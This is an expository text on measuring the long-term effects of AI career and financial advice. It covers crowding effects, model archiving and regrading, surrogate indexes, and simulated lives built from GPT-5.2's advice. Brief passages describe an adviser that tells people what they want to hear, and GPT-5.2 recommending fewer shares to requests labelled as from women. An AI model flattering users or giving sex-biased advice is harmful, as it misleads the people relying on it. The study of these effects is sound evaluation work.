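Popular advice can change its own results. If a few widely used models all recommended nursing as a career, the extra nurses could push pay down far enough to make the advice wrong.

A hypothetical country has 500,000 nurses, and every 1 percent increase in their number lowers their pay by 0.5 percent. In a trial, an AI adviser makes the case for nursing to 1,570 people, and their enrolment rate is 20 percentage points higher than the comparison group's. That adds 314 nurses and lowers pay by about 0.03 percent, too little to notice. The developer then releases the adviser to the public, and it persuades 100,000 extra people to enrol, which lowers pay by about 10 percent.

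| | Trial | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Extra nurses | 314 | 100,000 |
| Fall in nurses' pay | 0.03% | 10% |
| Yearly pay, compared with the office job | about 7,990 more | 4,200 more |
| Result at 55, compared with the office job | about 96,000 ahead | 6,600 behind |

The trial's result was correct for its participants, but it would mislead the developer about what happens after release. In a real labour market, the fall in pay might be much smaller or larger and might not last as long. Where a government sets nurses' pay, the extra nurses might struggle to find jobs instead. If colleges had no spare places, the advice would change who became a nurse without increasing the number of nurses. Each participant who got a place would take it from someone outside the trial, whose loss the evaluator would never record.

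In this example, the half a million people who were already nurses would each lose 3,800 a year, though none of them asked for advice. Patients might get better care, and office workers who stayed might earn more because fewer people wanted their jobs. A larger trial with the same design would miss these effects too, because it compares people in the same labour market. If the adviser became popular during the trial, nurses in both groups would earn the reduced pay.

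Simulations can also miss the effects of many people taking the same advice. Choukhmane and colleagues based the investment returns in their simulated lives on the history of the American stock market, regardless of how many people took the advice. That is sensible for studying one saver at a time. But GPT-5.2 steered nearly everyone towards shares, and about 7 percent of its answers named products from a single company, Vanguard. If half of all adults followed such advice, share prices and competition between investment companies might change.

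An evaluator can measure some of these effects by randomising whole towns. The adviser's answer could go to every office worker who asks about nursing in some towns, to half of them in others, and to nobody in the rest. The evaluator can then see how the advice affected people who never got it by comparing those who missed out in the half-and-half towns with those in the towns where nobody received it. This requires many towns, because people in the same town share a labour market and so are not separate tests. It also fails if nurses commute between towns or if a national agreement sets their pay.

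### Archives, reference models and regrading

The evaluator should keep each round's questions, complete answers and marking scheme, along with the model's name, date, settings and instructions. Storing several answers to each question helps, because a model can give different advice when asked the same thing twice. If the model searched the web, the evaluator also needs copies of the pages it found. Real conversations about work and marriage contain private details, so participants have to agree to long-term storage before they start.

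When a developer announces that it will withdraw a model, evaluators have only until the withdrawal date to collect more of its answers. OpenAI advises programmers to send typical requests to both the old and the new model before switching. Evaluators can do the same with the whole set of test questions.

A *reference model* is a model that the evaluator keeps unchanged and tests again in every round. It has to be downloadable, since a company can withdraw any model that runs only on its own computers. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is downloadable, scores 149.7. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could still be tested after OpenAI had shut down GPT-5, provided that someone kept a copy and a computer that could run it. Because the reference model stays the same, a change in its score larger than chance would explain means that the test has changed.

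Epoch AI similarly holds its index steady by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other scores can still move when the set of tests or the data changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions to the index in July. An earlier edition of the scores had Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2, by 154.0 to 152.0, while a later table has GPT-5.2 ahead, by 153.8 to 153.4. These differences are well within the index's margin of error, and anyone comparing the two models should take both scores from the same edition.

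The evaluator can apply the same principle to the two rounds of the advice test by regrading them. Suppose the adviser answered the same 500 questions in both years, but the evaluator used a new grader in 2031.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from 2026 | 70 | 76 |
| Answers from 2031 | not marked | 78 |

The published scores rose 8 points, from 70 to 78, but the new grader gives the old answers 76, so 6 of those points come from easier marking and the comparable gain is 2. If the old grader still works, the evaluator should use it to grade the new answers too. A score of 72 would confirm the gain. A score of 65 would mean that the advice improved under one grader and got worse under the other, and people would have to read the answers and decide which grader was right.

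If the questions had also changed, the evaluator would need the reference model. Suppose the reference model, scored by the new grader, gets 72 on the 2026 questions and 73 on the 2031 questions. The new questions are then about 1 point easier, which leaves the adviser with a gain of about 1 point. This assumes the new questions are easier by the same amount for both models, which is more likely if they are similar.

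Shared questions also reduce the effect of chance. If marks vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 20, the gap between two rounds of 500 different questions must be about 2.5 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a gain of 2 could easily be luck. If both rounds use the same questions and the old and new marks have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of about 1.8 is enough. Developers may train their models on questions that have become public, so the evaluator should keep most of the shared questions private and replace a few in each round.

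### What nobody can restore

Once a developer has withdrawn a model without releasing its weights, outsiders can't ask it new questions. For example, an evaluator in 2056 might suspect that GPT-4o discouraged single mothers from retraining. Saved transcripts could settle this only if enough single mothers had asked about retraining and mentioned that they were single mothers.

A downloaded model would still answer questions in 2056, but its answers would be based on what it learned before 2026. If asked about nursing, it would quote outdated fees and wages. The evaluator could give it current figures, but would then be testing a combination of old model and new facts that no user ever had.

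The first users will also have changed, and a new trial might not be able to recreate the original "no advice" group. In 2026 an evaluator can still find many 25-year-olds who have never asked a chatbot for advice, but by 2056 there may be hardly any. People's standards may shift too. A panel of nurses in 2056 might mark down an answer that a 2026 panel thought sensible, and regrading would reveal the disagreement but not which panel was right.

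If the evaluator of a 2026 trial leaves out a comparison group or loses the list of who received which answer, no later trial can fill the gap, because its participants would be starting their careers in a different labour market.

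## Estimating late outcomes from early ones

By 2031, an evaluator who began a trial of nursing advice in 2026 will know who finished the degree and what everyone has earned so far, but the participants will be only 30, and their results at 55 will still be 25 years away. If the evaluator can find records of people who were 30 in about 2001 and 55 in 2026, those records can help predict the participants' later results.

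A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. Doctors testing a cancer drug, for instance, may measure tumour size rather than wait to see how long patients live. One surrogate seldom captures everything that matters, so in *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several into a *surrogate index*, a single prediction of the late outcome.

### How the index works

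The evaluator needs data on two groups of people. In the trial, the evaluator knows who received which advice and how everyone was doing at 30. In the older group, the evaluator knows how people were doing at both 30 and 55, but not what advice anyone received. The method has three steps:

1. Use the older group to work out how the early measures predict the late outcome.
2. Apply that prediction to every person in the trial.
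3. Subtract the average prediction in the comparison group from the average in the advised group.

Suppose the early measures are whether someone had completed a nursing degree by 30 and her average yearly pay from 25 to 30. The late outcome is her total earnings from 31 to 55. In the older group, people with the degree later earned £40,000 more than people without it who had the same early pay. Each extra £1 of yearly pay before 30 was associated with £3 more in later earnings. In the trial, the advice raises completion by 6 percentage points and lowers early pay by £1,200 a year, because some people are studying instead of working.

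| Early measure | Effect of the advice | Weight from the older group | Predicted effect on later earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the degree | +0.06 | £40,000 | +£2,400 |
| Yearly pay, 25 to 30 | −£1,200 | 3 | −£3,600 |
| Surrogate index | | | −£1,200 |

On this estimate, the advice will cost the average worker £1,200.

In general, write *Y* for the late outcome, *s* for a person's early measures and *x* for what the evaluator knew about her at the start, such as her age and savings. The index is

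*μ*(*s*, *x*) = the average of *Y* in the older group among people with the same *s* and *x*

and in a randomised trial

estimated effect = average *μ* in the advised group − average *μ* in the comparison group

When the prediction is a weighted sum, as in the table, the evaluator can multiply the effect on each surrogate by its weight and add the results.

### What the evaluator has to assume

| Assumption | What it means for the nursing trial | How it could fail |
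|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | Chance decided who got which advice, or the evaluator recorded everything relevant that did | A counsellor gave the case for nursing to the keenest workers |
| Surrogacy | The advice affects later earnings only through the early measures, and nothing unrecorded influences both early and later results | The advice also helped in a way that neither early measure picks up |
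| Comparability | People with the same early measures and background go on to earn the same on average in both groups | Nurses' pay has fallen since the older group's time |

Randomising the advice satisfies the assumption in the top row. The surrogacy assumption comes from Ross Prentice's 1989 paper on medical trials. Athey and colleagues say that earlier writers assumed comparability without stating it. They use "comparability" only for the link between early and late outcomes, which is narrower than comparability between two rounds of a test.

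Suppose the adviser also told workers to look for employers who pay for further training. Many took such jobs at the same starting pay and won promotions in their forties. If this was worth an average of £3,000 per person, the true effect of the advice was −£1,200 + £3,000 = +£1,800. An evaluator relying on the index would have rejected advice that made people better off.

Athey and colleagues show how to put limits on this error. If the other two assumptions hold, and the advice changes the late outcome by at most *c* beyond what the surrogates capture, the true effect lies within *c* of the index. In the example, any missed benefit above £1,200 changes the sign. The evaluator can't calculate *c* from the data, but can ask careers experts whether a missed benefit of that size is plausible. If *c* has no limit and the late outcome could be any number, an effect of any size remains possible.

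Adding surrogates can make the assumption more reasonable. A school programme might raise later wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, so a mathematics test alone would miss part of the benefit. Athey and colleagues also compare an informative advert with a misleading one that attracts just as many clicks. Measuring time spent on the seller's website as well would help to tell them apart. For nursing advice, enrolment is a little like a click, and completing the degree is a better sign of serious interest.

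Nobody can check surrogacy or comparability using only the data the method needs, because neither group has records of both the advice and the late outcome. Researchers have to test the method on trials whose late results they already know.

### A job-training programme over nine years

Athey and colleagues used data from GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised quarterly employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the late results aside and tried to estimate the nine-year effect from the early ones. In place of an older group, they used 13,725 people from three other Californian sites, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

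| Early data used | Average employment gap so far | Estimate from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of data, the index was nearly right, but the plain gap between the groups was almost twice the true figure because the programme's effect faded. The index allowed for fading because its weights came from nine years of records, in which early work only partly predicted later work. The index was also close for earnings, at $239 a quarter compared with the actual $249. For employment, its standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year result, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 35 percent.

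The test was easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the first 18 months, so the data already covered a sixth of the period being estimated. An evaluator at the time also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough. The estimate had risen with every added quarter, which would at least have been a sign that it had not settled.

The researchers used the full records to test the assumptions. After they accounted for one quarter of early results, being in the programme still made a 5.2-point difference to long-run employment, so one quarter was not enough for surrogacy. When they accounted for six quarters, the remaining difference was 0.4 points, well within what chance could produce.

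The comparability assumption did not hold, since people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records and background. The index still came close, and the researchers' formula for the bias may explain why. If everyone in Riverside works slightly less, both arms of the trial shift by the same amount, and the shift cancels out when the arms are compared. The estimate becomes biased when early work predicts later work more strongly in one place than in the other.

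The estimate also depended heavily on the assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4 points.

The Riverside programme urged people to take any job, so its benefit appeared almost at once. A nursing student, by contrast, is halfway through her course after 18 months and has no salary. An index based on her pay at that point would count the earnings she gave up to study as evidence that the degree had failed.

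### Nine trials with results after five to twenty years

One success could be luck. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in eight countries in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The trials tested cash grants, school uniforms, deworming pills, psychotherapy and other help, and measured outcomes 5 to 20 years later. The paper compared each trial's actual late effect with the one that an index based on earlier surveys would have predicted.

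The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated it by about 0.05, or nearly half. Ten versions of the method, from simple regression to machine learning, all underestimated effects by an average of 0.05 to 0.07. The shortfall was greater for larger effects. A true effect of 0.3 was typically estimated at about 0.09, and random error in the trials' own results explains only part of that gap.

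Bernard and colleagues suggest that the index misses some of the ways a programme helps. Deworming might raise a child's later income through schooling, which the surveys measured, and through social and emotional skills, which they did not. If both effects are positive, leaving one out makes the estimated total too small. The researchers also attribute the underestimate to predictions that lie too close to the average. That explanation is weaker, because well-calibrated predictions from incomplete information always vary less than the real outcomes, and this doesn't shrink the gap between two groups if the surrogates capture the treatment's whole effect.

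The researchers propose treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the benefit, but that would be risky for a single piece of advice. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the index must have been too high in many cases. They also learned the weights from each trial's own comparison group, which nearly guaranteed comparability. An evaluator who had to use people from an earlier generation could do worse.

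They found that accurate predictions did not noticeably reduce the bias, which is their most useful result for choosing surrogates. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and indexes at the upper end were about as biased as the rest. A surrogate can predict a late outcome very well even if the treatment does not change the surrogate. For example, a nurse's savings at 55 may be very predictable from her parents' wealth, but no advice will change her parents' wealth.

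The index was also less accurate for complicated programmes. Its average absolute error was 0.059 for simple ones, such as a cash grant, and 0.107 for those with several parts or with content that varied from person to person. With only 16 treatments to compare, chance could explain the difference. But AI advice belongs in the complicated group, since its content also varies from person to person.

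### What online companies have found

Companies that run websites and apps have tested surrogates far more often than anyone else, though over much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments in which Netflix tried 1,098 variations of its personalisation algorithms. The researchers used 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days, then compared their conclusions with those from all 63 days of data.

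The conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time, but 79 percent of the 63-day results showed no significant difference, so always predicting "no difference" would have been right that often. Of the changes that the index classified as improvements, 79 percent were also improvements in the 63-day data. The index identified 65 percent of all the improvements in the 63-day data. Using it would never have led Netflix to launch a change that the 63-day data showed to be significantly harmful.

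Zhang and colleagues think missing a third of the improvements is acceptable, since Netflix could make up for it by running about 53 percent more of the short experiments. A developer comparing hundreds of small changes to an AI adviser could reason the same way, but a worker deciding whether to leave her job could not, because she gets only one try.

The specialists at the 2026 workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues mostly agreed that early and late effects point in the same direction. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The size of an effect changes more often. When Pinterest tried out badges, daily users rose by 7 percent at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent. Participants could name several effects that reversed, but they thought published accounts exaggerate how often this happens,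 because reversals make better stories.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from a random group's feeds, including checks against clickbait | After a month, more activity on most measures | After two years, less activity |
| Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them | Less time on the site | After a year, more time than in the comparison group |
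| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5 percent | After three months, watch time up |
| Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

In Facebook's two-year experiment, people were seeing about 0.4 percent more items after a month. Anyone who stopped the experiment then would have concluded that removing the checks was good for the company. Advice could go wrong in a similar way if an adviser tells people what they want to hear, and they feel encouraged for a month but regret the decision after a year. A nursing degree is more like the notifications, because its costs come early.

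The workshop's evidence that reversals are rare has gaps. Platforms usually stop experiments that are going badly, so they know less about how harm develops over time. Participants also judged surrogates mainly by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. They often struggled to find a better surrogate than an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as early visits for later visits. They expected such early measurements to work badly for radical changes and when one goal gains at another's expense in the short run. Both conditions apply to leaving a job for a degree.

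### When better early results mean worse late ones

The *surrogate paradox* occurs when the surrogate gives the wrong sign for the late effect. It can happen when the surrogates miss benefits or harms, as in the nursing example, but also when they capture every path from the advice to the outcome. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain why with the example of a streaming service. People with a lot of free time watch more films and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so the company's records exaggerate how much watching films makes people stay. A new feature that gets people to watch more doesn't give them more free time, so an index based on those records will overestimate how many subscribers the feature keeps.

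The weight of 3 on early pay in the nursing example probably has the same fault. In the older group, some people had low pay before 30 because they were ill or couldn't find steady work, which also reduced their later earnings. The nursing students have low pay because they are studying. If the true weight for them were 1, the index would be £2,400 − £1,200 = +£1,200. Any weight below 2 would make it positive, even without counting benefits that the surrogates miss.

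An invented case shows the full paradox. An adviser tells workers to take whichever job pays most now. Half are well connected, so their early pay rises by £2,000 and their later careers are unaffected. The others follow the advice into unstable jobs and lose £500 a year of early pay. They can then no longer afford a training course, and missing it lowers each worker's later earnings by £10,000. Average early pay rises by £750, so with a weight of 3 the index predicts a gain of £2,250, but later earnings actually fall by an average of £5,000.

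An evaluator might have noticed the problem by looking at the two kinds of worker separately, if someone had recorded which was which. The risk also grows when people try to improve the surrogate itself, and it would be greater still if a developer trained an adviser on one. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company that finds people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on the seventh day will rise, but it will no longer predict later activity as it did before.

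### Precise estimates that are wrong

An estimate from a surrogate index often has a narrow margin of error. Part of that precision is real, because savings at 55 depend on inheritances, illnesses and luck that have nothing to do with the advice, and predicted savings leave out most of this noise. In the nine trials, Bernard and colleagues found that the index's standard errors averaged 52 percent of those from the actual late outcomes.

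Poor surrogates make the margin even narrower. Suppose savings at 55 have a standard deviation of 200,000, and each arm of the trial has 1,570 people.

| Outcome used | Standard deviation | Margin of error on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actual savings at 55 | 200,000 | ±14,000 |
| Prediction that explains 10 percent of the variation | 63,000 | ±4,400 |
| Prediction that explains 1 percent of the variation | 20,000 | ±1,400 |

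The margins for the predictions ignore any error in the weights. The bottom row is also misleading. Surrogates that explain almost nothing about savings at 55 give the most precise-looking estimate, because the predictions hardly differ from one person to the next. This happened in the job-training study, where the index with one quarter of data put the effect on employment between about 0.5 and 1.7 points, but the true figure was 6.4.

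Sigerson and colleagues say that these intervals cover ordinary statistical error, the "known unknowns", but not hidden confounding. They add that one precise estimate that later proves wrong can destroy trust in the method. An evaluator should therefore publish a second, wider range that allows for a missed effect. If experts think the nursing surrogates could miss up to £3,000 in either direction, the estimate of −£1,200 becomes a range from −£4,200 to +£1,800, before adding the usual margin for chance.

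### Allowing for hidden causes

Bibaut and colleagues propose learning the weights from past experiments instead of ordinary records. If many old trials each changed early pay at random, the evaluator can measure how much later earnings changed with it, without distortion from free time or family money. The workshop participants preferred this approach too. But it needs at least as many long trials as there are surrogates, and many of the companies at the workshop had too few. Participants also warned that weights from one kind of experiment can be badly wrong for another. For career advice, hardly any suitable trials exist.

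*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) describes a method that uses ordinary records for cases in which something unrecorded, such as motivation, affects both the early and the late results. As an earlier example showed, adjusting for one imperfect questionnaire about motivation may remove only a small part of the bias. Hung and Chen use two imperfect indicators, which they call proxies. For the nursing trial, these might be a persistence test that everyone takes at 25 and a survey about career confidence at 30.

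The evaluator looks for a formula *h* that combines the persistence test *W* with the early measures *s* and background *x*. Within the older group, *h* has to give the right average late outcome at every level of the confidence survey *Z*:

average of *h*(*W*, *s*, *x*) given *Z*, *s* and *x* = average of *Y* given *Z*, *s* and *x*

The test's errors would distort an ordinary prediction based on it. Here, the two proxies are related only because both reflect motivation, so the evaluator can use the survey to correct for those errors. The evaluator then uses *h* instead of the ordinary index in the trial.

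The method replaces one strong assumption with several others:

- The advice must still affect the late outcome only through the early measures.
- Motivation and the recorded characteristics must be the only things that confound the results.
- The persistence test must be unrelated to the advice, the early results and the confidence survey, except through motivation and background.
- Career confidence at 30 must have no bearing on later earnings once the evaluator accounts for early results, background and motivation.
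- The two proxies must carry enough information that no difference in motivation goes completely undetected.
- People with the same motivation, early results and background must have the same late outcomes on average in both groups, and motivation must show up in the persistence test in the same way.

Hung and Chen tried this on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the data from one randomised trial into two halves. They hid the fourth-year results in one half and the record of who got the training in the other, then predicted the fourth-year results from those of the second and third years.

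| Method | Effect on weekly earnings in year four | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The trial itself | $15.30 | 5.49 |
| Ordinary surrogate index | $7.05 | 3.70 |
| Ordinary index with the proxies as extra controls | $7.30 | 3.69 |
| Proximal index | $16.43 | 7.92 |

The proximal estimate is much closer to the trial's result, and the same is true for employment. But the proximal estimate's 95 percent range, about $1 to $32, also includes the ordinary index's estimate. The random split made the two halves comparable, and the prediction covered only one extra year.

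The proxies are also open to question. Hung and Chen's proxies were whether someone held a GED, an American equivalent of a high-school diploma, and whether English was their first language. The method works only if a GED is related to early earnings solely through hidden traits and recorded background. That assumption would fail if employers asked for a diploma. The nursing proxies have similar problems, since confidence at 30 might well help someone win a promotion at 40. An evaluator could report the proximal estimate next to the ordinary one and treat a large gap between them as a sign of hidden confounding. Neither method would detect the £3,000 benefit in the nursing example, because that benefit does not pass through the early measures.

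### From months to decades

The evidence is strongest over periods far shorter than a career. Netflix predicted two-month outcomes from two weeks of data, and the slowest reversal in the table took two years to appear. The job-training study covered nine years, and the longest of the nine trials covered twenty years.

Bernard and colleagues expected the index to become less accurate as the gap between the early measures and the outcome grew. They estimated that the average error rose by 0.006 to 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year, though chance could explain the increase. If the increase were real and continued in a straight line, a gap of 25 years would add 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations to the error, which is more than the average effect of the programmes they studied. Researchers tend to follow people longest when the early effects were large and likely to last, so these trials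 may make prediction look easier than it usually is.

A longer gap also requires older data. When the trial's participants reach 30 in 2031, the most recent people with complete records up to 55 will have been 30 in 2006. Weights estimated from their records will reflect the nursing pay, house prices and childcare of the years since then. An evaluator could use newer data by joining two shorter predictions, one from 30 to 40 based on people who have just turned 40, and one from 40 to 55. This works only if measurements at 40 capture everything about earlier life that still affects the outcome at 55, so the evaluator has to assume surrogacy twice.

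People may also keep using the adviser. If a worker who got advice at 25 consults the same system at 35 about a promotion and at 45 about her pension, the later advice will also affect her earnings, and measurements taken at 30 can't capture that. Sigerson and colleagues list such continuing treatments among the unsolved problems, because a permanent change to a website keeps affecting people after the experiment ends.

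Findings over months can support claims about decades only if there is a separate reason to expect the link between early and late outcomes to last. A good result after two months may justify choosing one version of an adviser over another for further testing, but it is very weak evidence about anyone's life at 55.

### Deciding whether a surrogate is fit for the advice

The right surrogates depend on the advice, so the evaluator should start by listing every way the advice could affect the late outcome and checking that an early measure covers each one. The measurements also have to come late enough, which for advice about a nursing degree means after the students have graduated and worked for a year or two.

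| Advice | Early measures | What they could miss | Likely fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more for retirement | Contributions, fees and debts after five years | Money withdrawn in a crisis, poor returns | Fairly good |
| Take a nursing degree | Completion, and pay two years after graduating | Back injuries, burnout, later promotions | Moderate for earnings, poor for health |
| Marry a particular person | Satisfaction after a year | Children, illness, money troubles, changes in either person | Poor |

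These ratings are judgements about how the advice works and still need testing. Retirement saving rates highest because much of the link between early and late outcomes is arithmetic. Money paid in at 30 will still be there at 60 unless someone spends it or the investments fail. A year into a marriage, most of what decides the outcome has not happened yet.

The evaluator next tests the surrogates on an old trial of similar advice whose late results are known. The evaluator sets those results aside, estimates them with an index built from the early data, and compares the estimate with the actual results. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of surrogates that have passed such tests, including their job-training result. Old college-advising trials, such as Georgia State University's, could provide the first entries for career advice.

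Before seeing the trial's results, the evaluator should also decide how large a missed effect would change the conclusion. An index of +£20,000 would still be positive after subtracting a missed harm of £3,000, but adding a missed benefit of £3,000 to an index of −£1,200 would make it positive. The certainty needed also depends on the decision. A developer choosing which of ten versions to test further can tolerate some mistakes, but telling the public that an adviser improves people's careers requires much stronger evidence.

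Whatever the index shows, the evaluator should keep following at least some of the participants. Attendees at the workshop agreed that validating a surrogate requires some long experiments, and that even a few are worth the cost. For the nursing advice, the evaluator should report in 2031 that completion rose by 6 points, early pay fell by £1,200, and the effect on later earnings could be positive or negative. By 2041 the participants will be 40, and their records will show whether the weight of 3 on early pay was roughly right.

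## Testing advice with simulated lives and forecasts

An evaluator who can't wait until 2056 can simulate how lives tend to unfold and see where an adviser's recommendations lead. The simulation can take a worker to age 55 in seconds. It can also run her life twice, once as a nurse and once in the office, with the same recessions and the same luck, so the evaluator sees both outcomes. But the simulation contains only what its builder knew or assumed about how lives work.

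### Running advice through a model of a life

Choukhmane and colleagues did this for financial advice. Each respondent wrote three messages to an AI system, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest their savings. The researchers dropped unusable answers and those an AI had probably written, which left 952 people. The first message averaged 43 words and the other two 27 each. Only a third of people gave a dollar amount when describing their finances. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* gives a typical request, from someone who asked where to invest $50 and then $25 a month.

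The simulation repeats five steps for every year of a person's life:

1. Pick a request at random from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status.
2. Replace the figures in the request with the simulated person's own.
3. Get an answer of up to 200 words from GPT-5.2.
4. Have GPT-5 mini turn the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. Draw the year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, and start the next year with the result.

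One simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810, had $24,380 saved, and wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, investing 15 to 25 percent of pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 mini turned this advice into a budget of $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for safe savings and $12,445 for diversified stock funds. A year later, the person had $43,310.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, all starting with no savings. GPT-5.2 kept no memory from one year to the next, so the study tests separate questions asked over a lifetime rather than a long relationship with one adviser.

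An earlier version of the paper details the economic assumptions. Choukhmane and colleagues assumed that safe savings earn 2 percent a year after inflation and that shares earn an average of 6.4 percentage points more, with large swings. Pay and job losses follow American survey data, and everyone still working retires at 65.

To judge the advice, the researchers compared it with the best choices in a *life-cycle model*, the standard economic account of how people should spread spending over their lives. A person in this model chooses spending *c* in each year *t* to make the expected total of

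*β*<sup>*t*</sup> × *c*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>1−*γ*</sup> / (1 − *γ*)

as large as possible over the years they live. The number *β* measures patience, and a value below 1 means that satisfaction next year counts for less than satisfaction now. The number *γ* measures how much the person dislikes risk and uneven spending.

### What GPT-5.2 recommended

| | Respondents' actual finances | Simulated people who always followed the advice |
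|---|---|---|
| Own any shares | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average portion of savings in shares | About 30% | About 65% |
| Have less than $10,000 | More than 20% in every age group | Almost nobody after 30 |

The simulated people retired with more than $1 million. They moved into safer investments after about age 45, as economists usually recommend, and kept only small amounts in single companies, gold or cryptocurrency.

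This comparison makes the advice look better than it is, because real people have made mistakes and had expenses that the simulated people did not. When the researchers applied one round of advice to respondents' actual finances, the proportion owning shares rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The researchers also acknowledge that the study does not show whether anyone would follow the advice.

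GPT-5.2 gave poor advice about job loss. When simulated people became unemployed, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 advised them to cut spending by about as much, even if they had plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, spending hardly falls, because people use their savings until they find work.

The advice also neglected *rebalancing*, which means buying and selling to return to a chosen mix of investments. If someone wants 60 percent of her savings in shares and a rising market takes the figure to 65 percent, she has to sell some shares to get back to 60. People who followed GPT-5.2's advice mostly stayed at 65, because it covered where to put new savings but rarely included moving existing ones. Their investments drifted with the market almost one for one, about twice as much as those of real households in an earlier study.

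Simple rules of thumb were common. Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent. In retirement, 98 percent of withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of savings, a limit that many financial advisers use.

The researchers then replaced the respondents' messages with their own request, which listed the person's finances, stated the economic assumptions and asked for advice based on life-cycle planning. Spending after job loss fell less and recovered sooner, and retired people used more of their savings, but rebalancing didn't improve. Adding the missing financial details to ordinary requests had changed little, so the gains probably came from how the researchers framed the question. An evaluator who tested only expert-written questions would have missed much of the problem with job loss.

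The advice also varied by chance. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the standard deviation was typically $3,220 a year for recommended spending and 6.5 percentage points for the portion invested in shares. Most of this variation came from GPT-5.2 writing different advice, and little came from the step that turned the advice into numbers.

### Who gets which advice

To compare users, the researchers reran the simulation with requests from one group at a time and kept everyone's luck the same.

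| Requests written by | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | 2.9 points less in shares |
| People who got at least one of five financial questions wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | 1.6 points less in shares |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial guidance | People who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Lower saving |

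Men mentioned shares and investment strategies more often in their requests, while women more often mentioned debt and safe savings. To find out whether GPT-5.2 treated men and women differently, the researchers took the 83 percent of requests that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. In a single year, the recommended portion in diversified share funds was 0.96 percentage points lower for requests written by women, whichever label was added. The female label lowered it by a further 0.54 points, whoever had written the request. Labels for race made almost no difference.

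Choukhmane told Vereckey that some difference in the advice given to men and women may be reasonable because they differ in life expectancy and income risk, but that the model could also have learned a bias from its training data. He added that AI financial advice has no clear benchmarks.

### Which conclusions depend on the economic model

GPT-5.2 favoured round numbers and recommended fewer shares to people labelled as women. Neither finding requires a theory of good financial decisions, but the wealth figures depend on assumptions. If shares returned 3 percentage points a year more than safe savings, instead of 6.4, the same advice would leave a smaller gap between men and women. Measuring average wealth also favours risk-taking, because an average doesn't show that people with fewer shares would lose less in a crash.

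Choukhmane and colleagues are more confident about principles that hold in most life-cycle models, such as building a reserve and owning a broad mix of shares, than about exact amounts. GPT-5.2's advice would be ideal for someone with a discount factor (*β*) of 1.034, who would value satisfaction ten years from now about 40 percent more than the same satisfaction today. But the life-cycle model leaves out several reasons to save: home buying, the wish to leave money to children, and the cost of care in old age. Advice that looks like far too much saving under this model may therefore be reasonable, just as an office worker saving for a flat would look irrationally patient under it.

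The criticism about job loss is stronger. With the *γ* of 5.3 that best fits GPT-5.2's advice, an extra dollar is worth about 39 times as much in a year when spending has halved. In almost any model of this type, the person does best by using her savings. The main exception is someone who can't access her savings. The simulation puts all savings in one ordinary account, but real people may have most of theirs in a pension.

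Rebalancing is more open to dispute. In this life-cycle model, the best mix of investments doesn't depend on how rich someone is, so a rise in the market is no reason to keep a larger portion in shares. Someone who becomes more willing to take risks as her wealth grows might reasonably let that portion rise. The model's best mix for young people also has a very high portion in shares, and GPT-5.2 recommended less. Economists can lower the model's figure by assuming that pay tends to fall when the stock market does. An evaluator should therefore run the same advice through several plausible models and report which verdicts change.

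### Careers and marriage

For the nursing simulation, suppose also that some students drop out after a year, having lost 30,000 in wages and paid 10,000 in fees, and return to their old jobs at the same pay. The table shows the average result at 55 for everyone who enrols, compared with staying in the office.

| Extra pay as a nurse, per year | Nobody drops out | 20% drop out | 40% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
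| 8,000 | +96,000 | +68,800 | +41,600 |
| 6,000 | +42,000 | +25,600 | +9,200 |
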